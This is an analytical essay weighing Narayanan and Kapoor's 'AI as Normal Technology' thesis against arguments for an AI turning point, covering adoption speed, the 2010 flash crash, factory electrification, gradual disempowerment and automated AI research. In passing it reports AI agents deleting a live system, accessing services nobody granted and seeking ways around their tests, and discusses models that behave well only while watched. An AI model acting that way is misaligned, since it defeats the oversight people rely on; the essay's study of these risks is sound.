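The best-known case against treating AI as exceptional is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people will stay in control of AI.

Their argument separates capability, meaning how well a system performs tasks, from power, meaning how far it can change its surroundings. Capability belongs to the system, but power depends on the environment that people design for it, as they put it in a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*. Applied to machines, the argument runs like this:

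1. Capability alone gives an AI system no power over machines.
2. People and organisations decide how much power to grant it.
3. Where mistakes are costly, they grant power slowly, after the system has done well at less important work.
4. Therefore, even a very capable AI system need not bring sudden or uncontrolled change.

Civilian life provides good evidence for the third premise. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Some hospitals tried a more complex tool, made by the company Epic, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,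 which is of little use to a doctor who has not yet spotted the infection.

In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan suggested a rule of thumb that, for now, an AI agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without people. Much of the record fits this rule. Waymo's cars do high-stakes work alone, but on specialised software. Language models that run office heating are general-purpose, but nobody has let them make high-stakes decisions alone. Amazon's Kiro came close to having all three properties when it deleted a live system.

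The second premise is weaker, because "people" do not decide together. Many organisations don't know that their industrial controllers are exposed to the internet, and nobody granted OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), writing that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They propose strengthening the targets, for instance by paying experts to find weaknesses in power grids and hospitals. The original essay also explicitly leaves out military AI. That is a large omission for a theory about physical power, since armed forces have been much quicker than hospitals to rely on AI for decisions that can kill people.

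Doing well at less important work is also an imperfect test of whether a system can be trusted with more important work. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it more important work. That would catch a robot that misbehaves openly, but not one that behaves well only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals. METR's reviewers, however, doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

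Competition could also push owners to give AI systems power too early. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if a person had to approve every action, the person would usually end up rubber-stamping them or the owner would lose to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs, and they note that regulation ended similar races to cut safety costs in industries such as meatpacking and steamboats. The record of self-driving cars supports their view so far, because Waymo outlasted the less cautious Uber and Cruise. These points make a strong case that people can keep control, but they don't show that people will, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their view is partly a recommendation.

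Narayanan and Kapoor also accept more of the turning-point claim than their title suggests. Narayanan told his audience that AI is transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution, which would meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. But they reject the claims that change will be sudden and that people will inevitably lose control.

### Software already runs aircraft, grids and markets

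A more direct objection is that software has controlled machines for decades without causing a break in history. Automatic devices protect power grids faster than any operator could, and autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey. Software has even caused a fleet-wide disaster without any AI. In 2018 and 2019, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, acting on faulty readings from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the noses of two aircraft down. Both crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the model, then approved corrected software, and airlines resumed flying the plane.

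Financial markets provide the best-documented example of programs acting on one another. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell a further 5 to 6 per cent in minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly, according to the official report quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared (CNNMoney, 2010). The index closed only 348 points down (MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash*, 2010).

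Regulators traced this "flash crash" to an ordinary trade. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The trader's program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished within 20 minutes, selling an average of at least 3,750 contracts a minute.

The rule seemed sensible because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But the early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs may resell within seconds, and each resale adds to the volume. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in the next minute. Each minute's volume is then 10,000 plus 0.09*k* times the previous minute's volume.

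If *k* is 1, the volume settles at about 11,000 and the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If *k* is 5, the volume settles at about 18,200 and the program sells about 1,640 a minute. Once *k* passes 11, the volume never settles, and the program sells faster and faster until it runs out of contracts. These numbers are invented, but the rule is real. The same arithmetic applies to a cascade of power plants.

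Several supposedly new features of AI control were present in the 2010 flash crash. Trading programs acted without human approval, faster than people could follow, and made each other's effects worse. Investigators had already blamed computer-guided selling for deepening the crash of October 1987. A familiar kind of safeguard, a five-second automatic pause in trading, helped stop the 2010 fall, and regulators later introduced more "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too far.

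But the selling program could do only one thing. It couldn't move to another market when trading paused, or look for a way around the pause, as OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their tests. Prices can also rebound in minutes, while a wrecked transformer can't be repaired that quickly. And automating markets and aircraft still left people to build the aircraft, maintain the computers and do most of the world's other work. Past automation is good evidence that fast, unsupervised software does not by itself change the course of history. It is much weaker evidence about a general system that could do nearly all of the remaining work, because no such system has existed.

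### Factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

Even a technology that changes almost everything can do so slowly. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the electric dynamo, or generator, to explain why computers had raised productivity so little. The dates and shares below come from History News Network and from a summary of David's paper, *The Dynamo & the Computer*.

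| Date | Progress of electricity |
|---|---|
| 1879 | Electric light bulbs are available |
| 1881 | Generating stations operate in New York and London |
| 1899 | Electric motors supply under 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories, and 3 per cent of US homes have electric light |
| About 1920 | Electric motors supply about half of factories' mechanical power |

Buildings and habits caused most of the delay. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and belts carried its power to machines stacked around it on several floors. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric one gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, a shift that *From Shafts to Wires* dates to between 1880 and 1930. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, but this required redesigning factories and retraining workers. David and Wright (1999), in *General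 Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity growth in US manufacturing accelerated markedly after the First World War, as this new kind of factory spread.

On the same timetable, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, AI would reach the halfway mark in about 2061. That starting date is arbitrary, and AI need not spread at the same pace as an earlier technology. But early figures also showed a gap between trying AI and relying on it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reported in September 2025 that almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's more careful "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users had been using them on any given day. In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson,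 who disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers, accepted that its effect on jobs had so far been slow, citing average US growth and unemployment below 5 per cent.

AI's abilities have improved much faster. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, more than 16 times as high.

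The index measures capability, so it doesn't show how many clients have replaced their freelancers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such rapid progress is compatible with their view. The progress does weaken one of their supporting arguments, that AI does well in exams but much less well at real work, because the index uses projects that people paid for.

Poor reliability could still hold back adoption. Narayanan points out that an agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 tasks out of 100, in which case it can take over those 70, or it might have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, in which case somebody needs to check all 100. His team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. A waterworks would need the first kind of agent, and a model's score on the Remote Labor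 Index does not show which kind it is.

In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI would often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Ajeya Cotra asked whether it might instead learn from fields with plentiful data and apply those skills elsewhere. General language models now lead Playground's ranking of systems that control robots, which gives her idea some support. But even if AI learns the skills this way, a factory still has to buy the robots, rearrange the work and satisfy its insurers.

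For machines, adoption is probably slow at first and then very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly distinguish making AI available from getting people to change how they work. But once a machine is connected, new software can change its behaviour without people having to change theirs. Waymo's corrected software for handling school buses reached the whole fleet in twelve days, and no passenger had to learn anything. The electrification of factories is therefore a good guide to how long it may take to install AI-controlled equipment, but not to how quickly that equipment's behaviour could change afterwards.

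### A loss of influence with no single moment

Kulveit and colleagues' political argument for a turning point depends on governments no longer needing people, but they also give a reason to avoid the phrase "turning point". They describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities or any coordinated attempt by AI systems to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer the economy, culture and the state both deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and simply by being needed. The second kind is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. As AI takes over people's work, both kinds weaken, and a loss in one area makes it harder to resist losses in another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against laws that would protect those workers.

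The process could be hard to see in ordinary statistics. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might keep getting richer through investments or state payments while making fewer important decisions. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving people who struggle to afford necessities in a booming economy.

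A gradual process can still have a point after which people cannot reverse it. Suppose people do 90 per cent of a country's essential work, and their share falls by five percentage points a year. Suppose also that the government could survive a general strike once that share was below 30 per cent. In the thirteenth year the share falls by the same amount as in every other year, but it drops below 30 per cent for the first time, and strikes stop being a threat to the government. People might discover this only when a strike failed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a more violent version, in which small disruptions weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe.

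The process also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios and notes that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade, voters and courts would have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also take slow harms such as growing inequality and concentrated power very seriously, but think they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

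Gradual disempowerment is an objection to the word "point" rather than to the scale of the change. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and historians still treat it as one of the great breaks in human history. The distinction matters in practice because someone watching for a dramatic takeover might miss a long series of decisions to hand over one more task, each of which looks reasonable.

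### Research before robots

The decisive change might also come before AI controls many machines. Toner (2026) advises people who expect a sudden shift in AI's effects to name the milestone that would cause it, and one of Toner's candidates is the full automation of AI research. AI research happens mostly on computers, so automating it would require few robots. If each generation of AI systems could design a better one, progress might become extremely fast. Capable robot software would be one of many results, so physical control would result from the turning point rather than cause it.

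Robotics in 2026 gives this view some support, because robot control improved partly as a by-product of better general models. METR's reviewers also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

Narayanan replies that the term "self-improving AI" covers too wide a range. At one extreme, a model proposes small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he compares to methods that have existed for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. He also argues that self-improvement would not automatically produce AI that transforms the economy, because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, a new medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however quickly AI invents it.

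His reply is stronger on these outside obstacles than on creativity. In July he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great flashes of scientific insight. According to Retraction Watch, in October OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, but it draws on only two case studies, and newer models have appeared since. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

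If this software-first view is right, history could change whether or not the AI controlled machines, because people might willingly build everything it designed. Control of machines would still influence how fast the discoveries took effect and whether people could stop them.

### Turning points usually get their names later

Historians have an advantage over forecasters in identifying turning points because they know what happened next. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common in English only after the publication of Arnold Toynbee's lectures in 1884, more than a century after the first water-powered cotton mills. Many workers in those mills would have noticed harder hours and cheaper cloth before they noticed a new era. People also see turning points in their own time that never arrive. A. J. P. Taylor wrote that German history reached its turning point in 1848 and failed to turn.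 Revolutions spread across much of Europe that year, but most had failed by the end of 1849.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI). They think anyone who declares that AGI has arrived can be proved right only in retrospect, because an AI system's importance depends on what people later do with it. The first atomic bombs, by contrast, were an obvious milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and the effects on world politics came quickly.

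The atomic bomb also shows that people sometimes recognise a turning point immediately, so this caution is not a reason to dismiss every warning. It applies most strongly to claims about permanence, because a few years of evidence cannot show that a change will last for centuries. A company that gives an AI system control of its pumps in 2027 can know whether its staff are still able to take back control, even though it won't know whether historians will care about the change.
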